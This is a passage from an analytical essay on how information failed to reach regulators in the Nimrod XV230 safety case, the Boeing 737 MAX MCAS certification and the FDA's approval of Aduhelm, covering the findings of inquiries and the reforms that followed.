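Both groups included hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the Cross-Feed/SCP duct. About two years before the accident, BAE's engineers had therefore listed the danger that destroyed XV230 but had not assessed it properly.

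An unfinished safety case can still be useful if its readers know what is missing. If BAE had written on the first page that 40 percent of the hazards remained open, the Ministry would have had an obvious reason not to sign and a list of what to finish first.

### The handover meetings of 2004

BAE presented its work to the project team and QinetiQ at handover meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that BAE gave them the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off. He also found that BAE deliberately kept the extent of the gaps from the Ministry. If he is right, this was worse than qualifiers gradually being lost as findings are passed on, because the company that did the analysis withheld the analysis's limits.

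The project team and QinetiQ could still have found the gaps by reading BAE's reports or asking good questions. Haddon-Cave criticised the project team for not reading the reports carefully or checking the work in any other way. The team had also put a relatively junior person in charge of the project without adequate supervision.

QinetiQ did even less. It sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, and its representatives asked no intelligent questions at the key meetings. It did not check whether BAE had rated the risks appropriately or included evidence that it had reduced them. It later signed off, contrary to the relevant regulations and standards.

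QinetiQ had also never clarified its role, and the project team had failed to properly appoint an Independent Safety Advisor to audit the safety case. It was not clear that anyone had agreed to audit BAE's work, although every role seemed from outside to be filled. QinetiQ had not done the checking, so its independence was of little use to the Ministry.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that BAE, the project team and QinetiQ each had a one in five chance of missing a serious hazard. If each checked independently, the probability that all three would miss it would be 0.2³, or 0.008. If the project team and QinetiQ simply accepted BAE's work, the probability would be 0.2. An official who counted three independent checks would then have underestimated this risk by a factor of 25.

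The project team could also have caught the error, because it had to rate the risks that BAE had left outstanding. It rated H73 "Tolerable". Such ratings generally combine how bad an accident would be with how likely it is, so even a fire that would destroy the aircraft can be rated tolerable if the assessors think it unlikely enough.

George Baber, who had led the project team, told the inquest that people at a meeting in August 2004 had categorised the hazards, and that the grade of "improbable" for this one had been too low. He said that, with what they knew now, they would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly. The forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)* contains a copy of a BBC report of his evidence.

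Another warning came in November 2004, when the SCP duct in a different Nimrod, XV227, ruptured. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The project team had not yet finished the safety case, and the rupture was a good reason to look at H73 again, although it would not have alerted anyone to an overflow during refuelling.

### Thirty years of safe flying

Haddon-Cave blamed much of the poor work on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* quotes his finding that one manager cared more about "an impressive-looking set of reports on time" than about their contents.

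A long record of successful flights is some evidence of safety, but weak evidence about rare events. If a fleet has flown 10,000 missions without a particular kind of fire, the chance of such a fire could still be about 1 in 3,300 per mission. At that rate, the fleet would have a 5 percent chance of flying 10,000 missions without one. The Nimrod's record was also shorter than it seemed, because the permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989. By 2004, the aircraft had been flying with it for only about 15 years.

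The project team was also under pressure to save money. The chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* in Haddon-Cave's review describes a logistics organisation whose main goal had become cutting its output costs by 20 percent over five years. The Ministry had meanwhile abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and stopped carrying out full airworthiness audits. Baber told Haddon-Cave that supervision had at times been lacking, and that he had felt "abandoned" when the Ministry removed a layer of senior officers above him who were responsible for airworthiness.

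The Ministry had received a warning about such pressures in July 1998, when a team reviewing the Nimrod fleet reported low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. The notes of a meeting that September describe the report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". Haddon-Cave could use those notes to show that people in the Ministry had considered the warning and rejected it. He thought these organisational failures partly explained the personal failures of Baber and his colleague Michael Eagles, but did not excuse them.

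The coroner had accused the Ministry of a "cavalier approach to safety". Haddon-Cave thought this unfair and blamed structure, culture and procedure rather than indifference. That view is hard to reconcile fully with his own description of the safety case as a story of "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism", though he may have been referring mostly to cynicism at BAE.

### Ten names

Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name. The Independent counts five from the Ministry, three from BAE and two from QinetiQ. The executive summary lists their posts:

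| Organisation | People criticised | Main failings, according to Haddon-Cave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BAE Systems | Chief Airworthiness Engineer, Task Leader, Flight Systems and Avionics Manager | Poor analysis; concealing how much remained undone |
| Nimrod project team | Team Leader, Head of Air Vehicle, Safety Manager | Signing off work without reading it carefully; rating H73 "Tolerable" |
| QinetiQ | Task Manager, Technical Assurance Manager | Signing off without reading the reports |
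| Defence Logistics Organisation | The first two Chiefs of Defence Logistics | Presiding over cuts and changes that distracted from safety |

Haddon-Cave could trace H73 from BAE's unfinished assessment through the handover meetings to the project team's rating, and state what each organisation had done at each point. This was much more than the investigators of the Hyatt Regency collapse could do, since they could not establish whether the fabricator had made its telephone call. The ten also included two people much more senior than those who worked on the safety case. General Sir Sam Cowan and Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger had run the logistics organisation during the cuts, and Haddon-Cave held them responsible for the conditions in which Baber's team worked.

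SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review* contrasts Haddon-Cave's approach with civil air accident investigations under international rules, which do not normally assign blame. He said he had criticised only conduct that fell well below what one could reasonably expect of someone of that rank and role, and had named people only where this was "necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest". A drawback of his approach is that people who expect an investigator to use their notes against them have a reason to write less down. In this case, though, ten people would have been easy to identify from their posts even if he had not named them, and the families had a strong claim to know who had done what.

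*Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a website hostile to the review, argues that the Ministry's failures went back to the mid-1980s, and that Haddon-Cave wrongly began his account in 1998 and blamed the officers who happened to be serving after that date. It also claims that those he named had no right of reply. That claim needs some qualification, because Haddon-Cave interviewed Baber and reported part of his defence, though an interview is not the same as a chance to answer the finished criticisms. The argument about dates is potentially more serious. An earlier decline would not excuse anyone for signing an unread report, but it would weaken the case against Cowan and Pledger in particular.

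### How those criticised responded

In a statement the day after the review came out, BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for its failings, apologised "unreservedly", and said it had already learned from the mistakes in its 2001 safety review. "Mistakes" is a milder word than Haddon-Cave's finding of deliberate non-disclosure.

BAE had been less contrite elsewhere. In *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, a Bloomberg extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company said that the cause of the crash "will never finally be determined". That is partly true, because the evidence left some doubt about where the fuel came from, but it has little bearing on whether BAE had finished the safety case. *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, a press report preserved by News Sniffer, quotes Haddon-Cave's complaint that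 BAE had been "a company in denial" throughout his review. Three weeks after the apology, the Campaign Against Arms Trade issued a press release titled *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009). The group was an established critic of BAE, so its summary of the chairman's views calls for some caution.

QinetiQ said at first that it wanted time to digest the report and would learn from it. Its chief executive, Graham Love, resigned within hours of publication. A spokesman said the company had been planning his succession for more than a year and that it was a mistake to link the two events directly (*QinetiQ chief resigns*, Physics Today, 2009). His departure is therefore poor evidence that anyone was held accountable for the sign-off.

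The Ministry of Defence apologised to those affected. It defended the steps it had taken since the accident by citing the end of air-to-air refuelling for the Nimrod MR2, a stricter inspection regime and the "personal assurances" of the Chief of the Air Staff. An outsider could verify the first two, but would need to know what the Chief had read and whom he had asked to judge his assurances.

The most serious personal consequence reported was a possible court martial. In March 2011 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in *An RAF officer faces court martial over Nimrod deaths* that military investigators thought they had enough evidence to charge Baber, by then an air commodore, and planned to refer the case to prosecutors. He faced a possible two-year prison sentence. A court martial would have to decide whether he had committed an offence, not whether his conduct had fallen well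 below what Haddon-Cave expected of him. David Geisen's two cases over Davis-Besse showed that tribunals can disagree about one person's guilt even when there is a detailed paper record.

### Duty holders

In December 2009 the Defence Secretary accepted most of the review's recommendations. Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009) puts the number at 80 out of 84. Aerossurance gives a total of 90, but Haddon-Cave wrote the recommendations, so his count is probably more reliable. The accepted proposals included an independent airworthiness authority under a senior officer, which became the Military Aviation Authority, and a new system of "duty holders", named people who answer personally for air safety. The later rules on senior managers in British banking are similar.

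The old system had also relied on named people. Its letters of delegation passed responsibility for airworthiness down a chain of officers, and Baber complained that a tier had been removed from that chain. Naming a responsible person was therefore not enough. That person also needed time to do the job, competent staff, and a superior who would notice if it was going badly. The reform may improve on this by combining personal responsibility with an authority that can question the duty holder from outside the chain of people trying to save money.

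A duty holder who relies on a bad safety case is in much the same position as Jack Gillum, who was legally responsible for connections that nobody in his firm had checked. Personal liability should give the duty holder a strong motive to ask what the reviewers read. It does not guarantee that the reviewers will answer honestly, and it could encourage a cautious officer to collect more signatures instead of better analysis. Haddon-Cave made his other recommendations partly in response to this danger. He wanted the Ministry to bring safety cases in-house, make them more focused and proportionate, and rename them "Risk Cases", presumably so that people would no longer begin by assuming the aircraft was safe.

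The Military Aviation Authority still uses the older name, "safety case". Its manual for people who prepare them, *MASSC Issue 3*, lists five things to consider, including whether the hazards are under control and how much confidence the safety case deserves. An annex provides a framework for checking a safety case, and one chapter covers common pitfalls, with examples from the Nimrod. This guidance is closer to what was missing in 2004 than another signature would have been, because it focuses on the quality of the argument.

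King's College London's *The challenges of an air safety culture and delivering air power* reports that the RAF changed its safety management system, including its approach to safety culture, in response to the review. Haddon-Cave praised the Military Aviation Authority in a 2013 speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. He had recommended creating such a body, so his approval is weak evidence that it works. Accident figures would also be hard to interpret, because fatal losses are rare and Britain's aircraft and their missions have changed a good deal since 2006. Better evidence would come from occasions when a duty holder grounded an aircraft or rejected a safety case, particularly if the record showed which document had prompted the decision and whether the duty holder had read it.

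## Boeing 737 MAX: a design change that did not reach part of the regulator

A new American airliner needs approval from an outside regulator, the FAA, whereas Britain's Ministry of Defence approved its own Nimrods. However, the manufacturer's employees do much of the approving on the FAA's behalf. Boeing took the 737 MAX through this process between 2012 and 2017. In 2016 its engineers extended MCAS, a flight-control function, to low-speed flight. Boeing told some people at the FAA about the change, but not the group that decided how much training pilots would need. Two of the aircraft later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

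### Who signs a compliance finding

Boeing holds an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets it run a unit of its own employees to do certification work for the FAA. An engineer in the unit checks part of a Boeing design against an airworthiness rule and signs FAA Form 8100-9, a statement of compliance. The engineer can make the compliance finding on the FAA's behalf if the FAA has delegated that decision, but otherwise can only recommend approval.

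After the crashes, the FAA asked a team from NASA, nine other aviation authorities and its own staff to examine the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people and the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes. The FAA at first delegated acceptance of about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans, and later delegated more. It initially kept the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated those too.

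The reviewers criticized the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. They did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use. They also found signs of undue pressure on the unit's engineers, and the FAA office had found similar signs when it interviewed those engineers itself.

Engineers in the unit were supposed to try to settle questions inside Boeing first. Boeing's guidelines allowed them to contact the FAA directly only to understand a documented method of compliance, and they then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. Such summaries leave a record, but having to report each call to their employer may deter engineers from calling.

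Boeing's manual also told the unit's engineers not to use Form 8100-9 to recommend approval of flight-test reports that the FAA had kept for its own decision. Other companies' units did recommend approval of such reports. The reviewers wanted the appropriate Boeing engineer to sign, so that the FAA would receive a named person's judgement with the data.

### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted further forward and higher up. In some manoeuvres they made the nose pitch up more than the rules allowed. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted without a command from the pilots and relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian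 Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, a faulty reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the crews lost control.

As first designed, MCAS could act only in a high-speed wind-up turn, at about Mach 0.6 to 0.8. This is a tight corkscrew that test pilots fly for certification and passengers should never experience. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, so its engineers extended MCAS down to about Mach 0.2. MCAS could then act at nearly any speed the aircraft flew, including around takeoff and landing.

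### A safety assessment of the earlier version

Boeing kept the requirements for the MCAS software in lettered revisions. Revision C covered only high speeds. Revision D, dated 30 March 2016, added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated its system safety assessment beyond Revision C. The team also could not find any documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the later software.

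Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the assessment when it added a low-speed case. This is plausible because air pushes harder on a stabiliser at high speed, but a crew flying slowly is often near the ground and has less height in which to recover.

The reasoning also depended on Boeing's assumption that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser just over one degree by then, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. The reviewers found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the four-second assumption, and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer to react to abnormal events.

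Boeing also concluded that several false activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to trim after each. But if the crew corrects only part of each movement, the errors add up. For example, with invented numbers, if each activation moves the stabiliser one degree and the crew undoes half of that, the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees out of position after five activations and corrections.

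In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces this result through Boeing's internal documents, including the Revision D requirements sheet. Boeing never gave the result to the FAA, and no specific rule required it to. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, while the detailed assumptions stayed in internal documents such as the Revision D sheet.

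### Two groups at the FAA, two groups at Boeing

The FAA's certification engineers decide whether a new airliner meets the airworthiness standards, and its Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG) decides the minimum training a pilot needs to move to it from an earlier model. The two groups have different staff and reporting lines. Boeing also dealt with them through separate groups. Its flight technical team, led by the chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, was responsible for telling the AEG whatever it needed to know.

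Training ranges from Level A, the lightest, to Level E. A pilot can complete Level B in a few hours on a tablet, while Level D generally requires a session in a full-flight simulator. Boeing wanted no more than Level B for the MAX because lighter training would save money for airlines that bought the plane. Boeing estimated that simulator training would have cost the company $243.6 million, according to its *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Department of Justice.

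The table traces information about MCAS through the meetings, emails and formal documents relevant to the training decision. It draws on the House committee, the Joint Authorities Technical Review and the facts Boeing accepted in its agreement with the Department of Justice.

| Date | Channel | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2015 | Briefing and follow-up conversation | Boeing tells the AEG that MCAS acts only in high-speed wind-up turns |
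| January 2016 | Formal issue paper | The FAA accepts Boeing's argument that it need not consider the combined effect of many small changes on training |
| March 2016 | Email | Forkner asks the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual; the FAA agrees |
| August 2016 | Provisional decision | The AEG sets Level B, unaware of the low-speed extension |
| Mid-November 2016 | Conversation | An AEG employee asks Forkner about a simulator flight; he does not mention the extension |
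| 22 November 2016 | Emailed edits to the AEG's draft report | Boeing proposes deleting a reference to MCAS |
| January 2017 | Email | Forkner reminds the AEG to delete MCAS |
| July 2017 | Published report | The AEG confirms Level B and does not mention MCAS |

The June 2015 briefing was accurate when Boeing gave it, but became misleading because Boeing changed the design and nobody corrected the briefing. The August decision was explicitly provisional, and Forkner wrote in an email that day that it assumed "no significant systems changes to the airplane". He therefore understood that a design change could reopen the question, but the AEG could reconsider its decision only if somebody told it about the change.

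### What the airworthiness engineers knew

The Department of Justice accepted that Boeing disclosed the low-speed extension to FAA staff responsible for airworthiness. This disclosure makes the case harder to describe as simple concealment by the company. But the statement of facts does not give the names of the people Boeing told or the channel it used.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans, or some other documents it submitted, to describe the low-speed function of MCAS. It also concluded that FAA technical staff would not have learned from the submissions which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Some FAA staff may have received briefings, but the reviewers had no access to the contents. An FAA engineer who knew that MCAS had been extended to low speeds had probably learned of it in a meeting, a conversation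 or a flight test. A colleague who later consulted the certification plans would have read about the older version.

The reviewers were also told that the certification authorities had agreed to leave the aircraft safety assessment out of Boeing's certification plan, but the only record they found of this agreement was the FAA's acceptance of the plan.

Boeing's choice of words also made MCAS less conspicuous. In 2013 a group of its employees discussed the risk that describing MCAS as a new function would bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to use the name MCAS only within Boeing and to describe the system to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing function. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA agreed to the plan. That employee was supposed to protect the FAA's interests, but the plan was meant to reduce the FAA's scrutiny.

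Boeing told the committee that it had not hidden MCAS, and that it had repeatedly named the system to the FAA and foreign regulators and described it as new. The committee, whose report Democratic staff wrote, accepted that Boeing had provided such information and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system, but objected to Boeing's emphasis. Earlier work by the Transportation Department's Inspector General, which the committee quotes, supports this objection. It found that Boeing's first briefings presented MCAS as a modification that would activate only under limited conditions, so FAA engineers did not make it a priority.

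### November 2016

On 15 November 2016 Forkner was flying a MAX simulator when he noticed MCAS operating at low speed. That day he messaged a colleague on the technical team that MCAS was now active down to Mach 0.2, at least according to a simulator engineer, and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them.

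By then Revision D was seven and a half months old. The people responsible for keeping the AEG informed had apparently learned about it by accident. Around the same time a senior engineer confirmed to Forkner that MCAS could operate outside wind-up turns and suggested colleagues who could tell him more.

Two days later the AEG emailed its draft report to Boeing for comment. Boeing's reply included Forkner's proposal to delete MCAS from the report because it was "outside normal operating envelope", the range of conditions an airliner ordinarily flies in. He gave the same reason in January. That description was fair for the original MCAS, but the new version could operate at ordinary speeds if the angle reading was high.

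### Whose failure was it?

Boeing's technical pilots or the AEG's FAA colleagues could have told it about the extension, but neither did. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that communication between the FAA's certification staff and the AEG was not good enough for the AEG to understand what MCAS meant for pilots. The AEG also had no reason to ask, since people given an incomplete description usually can't tell that anything is missing.

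In early 2021 the Department of Transportation Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The FAA still had a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS and did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the first crash. The House committee blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The two accounts are compatible, but they point to different remedies: better enforcement by the FAA if people broke the process, and a change to the process itself if they followed it.

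The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It argued that if the FAA had fully understood MCAS, it would probably have opened an issue paper, a formal document for settling a certification question with the manufacturer. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. The reviewers already knew how the crashes had happened, so they may have overestimated how easy this would have been to notice in 2016.

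Informing the AEG might not have been enough to prevent the crashes. The group learned about the low-speed extension after the Lion Air crash, and Boeing sent airlines a message about MCAS on 10 November 2018. The FAA let the MAX keep flying, and the Ethiopian crash followed four months later. In January 2019 Boeing was still arguing to the AEG that pilots did not need to know about MCAS. If the AEG had known the full facts in 2016, it might have accepted that argument, or it might have required simulator training, which would at least have given crews practice. A design change, such as comparing two sensors, would have protected passengers without depending on how quickly a pilot reacted.

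### The 2021 settlement with Boeing

In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the AEG, and agreed to defer the prosecution for three years. Boeing accepted a statement of facts and payments totalling $2.51 billion:

- $1.77 billion in compensation to airlines, less what Boeing had already paid them
- $500 million to the relatives of those who died
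- a criminal penalty of $243.6 million

The penalty was less than a tenth of the total and the lowest fine in the range prosecutors had worked out. It equalled the amount they calculated Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training.

Prosecutors decided that Boeing did not need an independent monitor, partly because, although two technical pilots had deceived the AEG, other employees had told different FAA staff about the extension. Boeing made the same point in its response, according to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021). These disclosures are reasonable evidence against a company-wide plot, but a weaker defence of how Boeing organised its dealings with the regulator, since the company had enough information to correct the AEG and had made two people responsible for doing so.

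The statement of facts did not name the two pilots, but Creamer Media's *Boeing settles 737 Max fraud charge with $2.5bn agreement* identified one as Forkner. He was not a party to the agreement, and Boeing had promised not to contradict the statement. The statement's admissions are therefore good evidence of what Boeing was willing to concede, but weaker evidence of what Forkner intended.

### The acquittal of Mark Forkner

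Prosecutors indicted Forkner in October 2021. The judge dismissed two of the six counts before trial, and in March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him of the other four. The four remaining counts were for wire fraud, so the jury had to decide whether he had schemed to cheat airlines out of money, not whether the AEG had received complete information. The jury gave no reasons for its verdict.

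His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had changed MCAS without telling him, and that he had become a scapegoat for the failures of others. The messages of 15 November strongly support the first claim for the period before that date. They support his defence less for the period afterwards, because he asked the AEG twice more to delete MCAS. He had written only that an engineer thought MCAS was active at low speed, and he could have misunderstood the change without meaning to deceive anyone. But according to Boeing's statement of facts, a senior engineer confirmed it to him. As in the Geisen proceedings over Davis-Besse, the documents showed what information the defendant had received more clearly than what he intended.

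The claim that Forkner was a scapegoat also has some merit. He did not design MCAS, choose the single sensor or leave the safety assessment at Revision C. The whole programme aimed for Level B training, and other employees were involved in the plan to call MCAS speed trim. In December 2014 he had written to a colleague that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would fall "squarely on my shoulders". But other people's larger mistakes do not explain why the AEG never received a correction from the team responsible for sending one.

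### The Boeing case in 2024 and 2025

In 2024 the Department of Justice determined that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to put in place a sufficient programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the original conspiracy charge, but relatives of the crash victims opposed the deal. In a court filing, *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts*, Ryan (2024) called the agreed account "limited" and offered the judge a longer one.

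The judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea agreement in December 2024. The following year the Department of Justice agreed to seek dismissal of the charge and not to prosecute Boeing further over the same conduct. O'Connor criticised the deal but granted the dismissal in November 2025, and relatives asked a federal appeals court to overturn it. Boeing had admitted the facts behind the charge in 2021, but it entered 2026 without a conviction in the case.

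The dismissal also meant that Boeing would not be tried on the charge. At a trial, FAA engineers might have testified about who told them of the low-speed extension and when.

### The 2020 reform law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Some of its disclosure rules describe systems much like MCAS. A manufacturer of large airliners must give the FAA the design details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that changes the flight path without a command from the crew. It must also submit the system's safety assessment and disclose any failure it has concluded would be hazardous or catastrophic. These duties apply even where the FAA has delegated the decision.

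A company must also report new information, or a change in design or analysis, that would materially alter what it has already submitted. Under this rule, Boeing could not have left the FAA with a description of the high-speed version because it considered the low-speed case less critical. Calling the system speed trim would not have avoided the duty either, because the duty depends on what a system does. The law does not guarantee that certification engineers will pass the information to the AEG, but it requires the FAA to make sure that flight manuals describe these systems and tell crews how to respond when they fail, so leaving one out should be much harder.

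The law protects delegated staff. The FAA must approve the individuals who join a manufacturer's unit, and the company may not forbid them to contact the agency. A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with their work breaks the law and can face a civil penalty. Interference includes harassment, threats, and giving unit members other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA.

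In February 2021 Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said he would press the FAA to implement the law "without delay", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021). That month the Department of Transportation Inspector General made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. But the Inspector General was not sure that the agency's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's unit. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, quotes the Inspector General's view that "much work remains".

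In 2001, an advisory group recommended changes to the FAA's rules on system safety assessments. The Joint Authorities Technical Review later urged the FAA to speed up those changes, and the FAA issued the final rule in August 2024.

In February 2024, an expert panel required by the 2020 law found that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and whom to lay off first. An engineer may worry more about a poor pay review than about open threats, and it is harder to prove that a poor review was a punishment.

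In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply. This incident concerned the condition of one aircraft rather than a new design, and the FAA's account of it is still an allegation. If the FAA is right, such pressure was still occurring more than two and a half years after Congress outlawed it, but the agency did find out about it.

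The disclosure rules are harder to assess from outside because much of what a manufacturer submits about a design is confidential. The clearest test would be a late change to a safety-critical system. The FAA could make such a test easier by recording when it learned of each change, who told it, and whether the AEG received the same information.

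## Aduhelm: unrecorded contacts between a drug company and the FDA

The FDA, the US medicines regulator, has long had rules about recording its dealings with companies and the reasons for its decisions. In June 2021 it approved Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, over the objections of its own statisticians, whose reviews are public. Congressional investigators later tried to reconstruct the agency's conversations with Biogen in the year before the company applied for approval, but could not establish how many there had been.

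### What the FDA must write down

Section 10.65 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Meetings and correspondence*, covers the FDA's meetings with people outside the agency. Under the current text, an FDA representative prepares a transcript, recording or memorandum "when the agency determines that such documentation will be useful". The section does not mention telephone calls.

This discretion dates from 2001. When the FDA proposed it, one commenter objected that the public would lose important information. The agency replied in its *Revision of Administrative Practices and Procedures* (2001) that its resources were limited, so the senior official at a meeting should decide whether a memorandum was worth the effort. But officials often can't tell at the time which meetings will matter later.

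The FDA has less discretion over documents it receives from others. It must promptly file all correspondence on a pending matter, including any meeting summary supplied by a participant. An internal FDA guide is also stricter than the regulation. It requires officials who discuss significant matters with outsiders, in person or by telephone, to write a memorandum, although they may leave out general discussion and arguments.

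Section 10.70 covers the FDA's decisions and leaves the agency little discretion over how to record them. According to FindLaw's copy, the file on every significant decision must contain the recommendations of the individual employees responsible, including "significant controversies or differences of opinion and their resolution". Anyone working on the matter may add a memorandum giving their own views. The author must date and sign each document, and nobody may alter or remove it afterwards. The FDA also requires electronic signatures to state their meaning. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's file on Davis-Besse would have fallen far short of these requirements.

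### Two identical trials, two different results

Aduhelm (aducanumab) is an antibody that removes amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two large trials of identical design, Study 301 and Study 302. An independent committee examined data from about half the patients and judged both trials unlikely to succeed, so Biogen stopped them in March 2019.

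More data had come in before the trials stopped, and their results now diverged. In Study 302, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points less than those on placebo, on an 18-point scale, but in Study 301 they did slightly worse than those on placebo. These results are in the minutes of an FDA council, which the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and Committee on Energy and Commerce published in *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022). The drug's main side effect was abnormalities visible on brain scans. That risk is acceptable only if the drug helps patients, so the argument about its effectiveness was also about whether it was acceptably safe.

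### The working group

At a conference in Philadelphia in May 2019, Biogen's head of research, Alfred Sandrock, told Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's neurology reviewers, about the new findings. Dunn suggested a formal meeting. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), by the staff of the two House committees, describes what followed, drawing on more than 500,000 pages from the agency and the company. At the meeting on 14 June, the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data together.

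The joint working group first met on 2 July. According to the record of that meeting, one of its tasks was to determine which of the FDA's five proposed options the data supported. Press reports quoted in Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month* say that three of the five would have led to immediate approval and only one to another trial before approval. Public Citizen, a consumer group, was a leading critic of the collaboration.

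The FDA's statisticians took part at first. Tristan Massie, the statistical reviewer, joined a small leadership team that planned to talk twice a week and report weekly to Dunn and to Samantha Budd Haeberlein, a Biogen vice president. In September 2019, Massie told colleagues that the data did not amount to substantial evidence that the drug worked. Around October, the group stopped inviting the statisticians.

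The agenda for the first meeting also included "Biogen support for record of meetings". Biogen then kept the minutes and emailed them to the FDA. Under the agency's guidance, FDA staff are expected to keep the minutes of formal meetings. Minutes from a company are much better than none, and FDA staff could correct them. But Biogen had a large financial interest in how the minutes described the agency's doubts, and after October the people with the strongest doubts were no longer there to check them.

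### Counting the contacts

The House staff asked both the FDA and Biogen for lists of their contacts and combined them. They reported "at least 115" meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges over the 12 months from July 2019. Their detailed breakdown comes to slightly more:

| Type of contact | Number | Record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working group meetings with Dunn and Budd Haeberlein | At least 45 | Mostly minutes kept by Biogen |
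| Working group meetings without them | 7 | Mostly minutes kept by Biogen |
| Other calls and email exchanges | 66 | No official record beyond scheduling emails |
| Total | At least 118 | |

The staff do not explain the difference between 115 and 118, though "at least 115" covers both. The total includes the 66 calls and emails, which make up more than half of it. Elsewhere the staff call these "additional", but they are additional only to the meetings, so adding them to the 115 to get 181 would count them twice.

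The FDA also could not produce a summary of at least four working group meetings mentioned in other documents, bringing the total number of contacts without a proper record to about 70. Staff had not archived all the minutes that did exist before the agency approved the drug. Medical Brief, relaying a Bloomberg report, says the FDA's records showed only 13 meetings with Biogen.

The House staff's figure of 66 does not separate calls from emails. This matters because emails can be filed later, while an unrecorded call leaves only what the participants remember. One call about the drug's chances of approval would also matter more than a hundred short calls about file formats. The count starts in July 2019, so it leaves out the conversation in Philadelphia that started the collaboration.

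The House staff treat the gaps mainly as departures from nonbinding FDA guidance. Section 10.65 may be a stronger basis for criticism. It let FDA officials decide whether to write memoranda, but required them to file the minutes and emails Biogen sent. The agency could perhaps reply that nothing was pending until Biogen completed its application on 7 July 2020. That would be a narrow reading, since the FDA and Biogen had spent a year preparing the evidence for the application.

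### A briefing document with two authors

On 6 November 2020 the FDA asked a committee of outside experts whether the evidence supported approval. The company and the agency normally write separate briefing documents for such a meeting, but for Aduhelm they wrote a joint one. The FDA had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs, and its cancer office had first made sure that the agency's reviewers agreed.

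The document had labelled sections for Biogen's position and the FDA's. On 9 October, FDA staff asked Biogen to move an FDA-written paragraph into Biogen's section, and it appeared there in the final version. An outside expert would have taken the paragraph for the company's argument, and could not have known that the regulator had helped to make the case it was supposed to be assessing.

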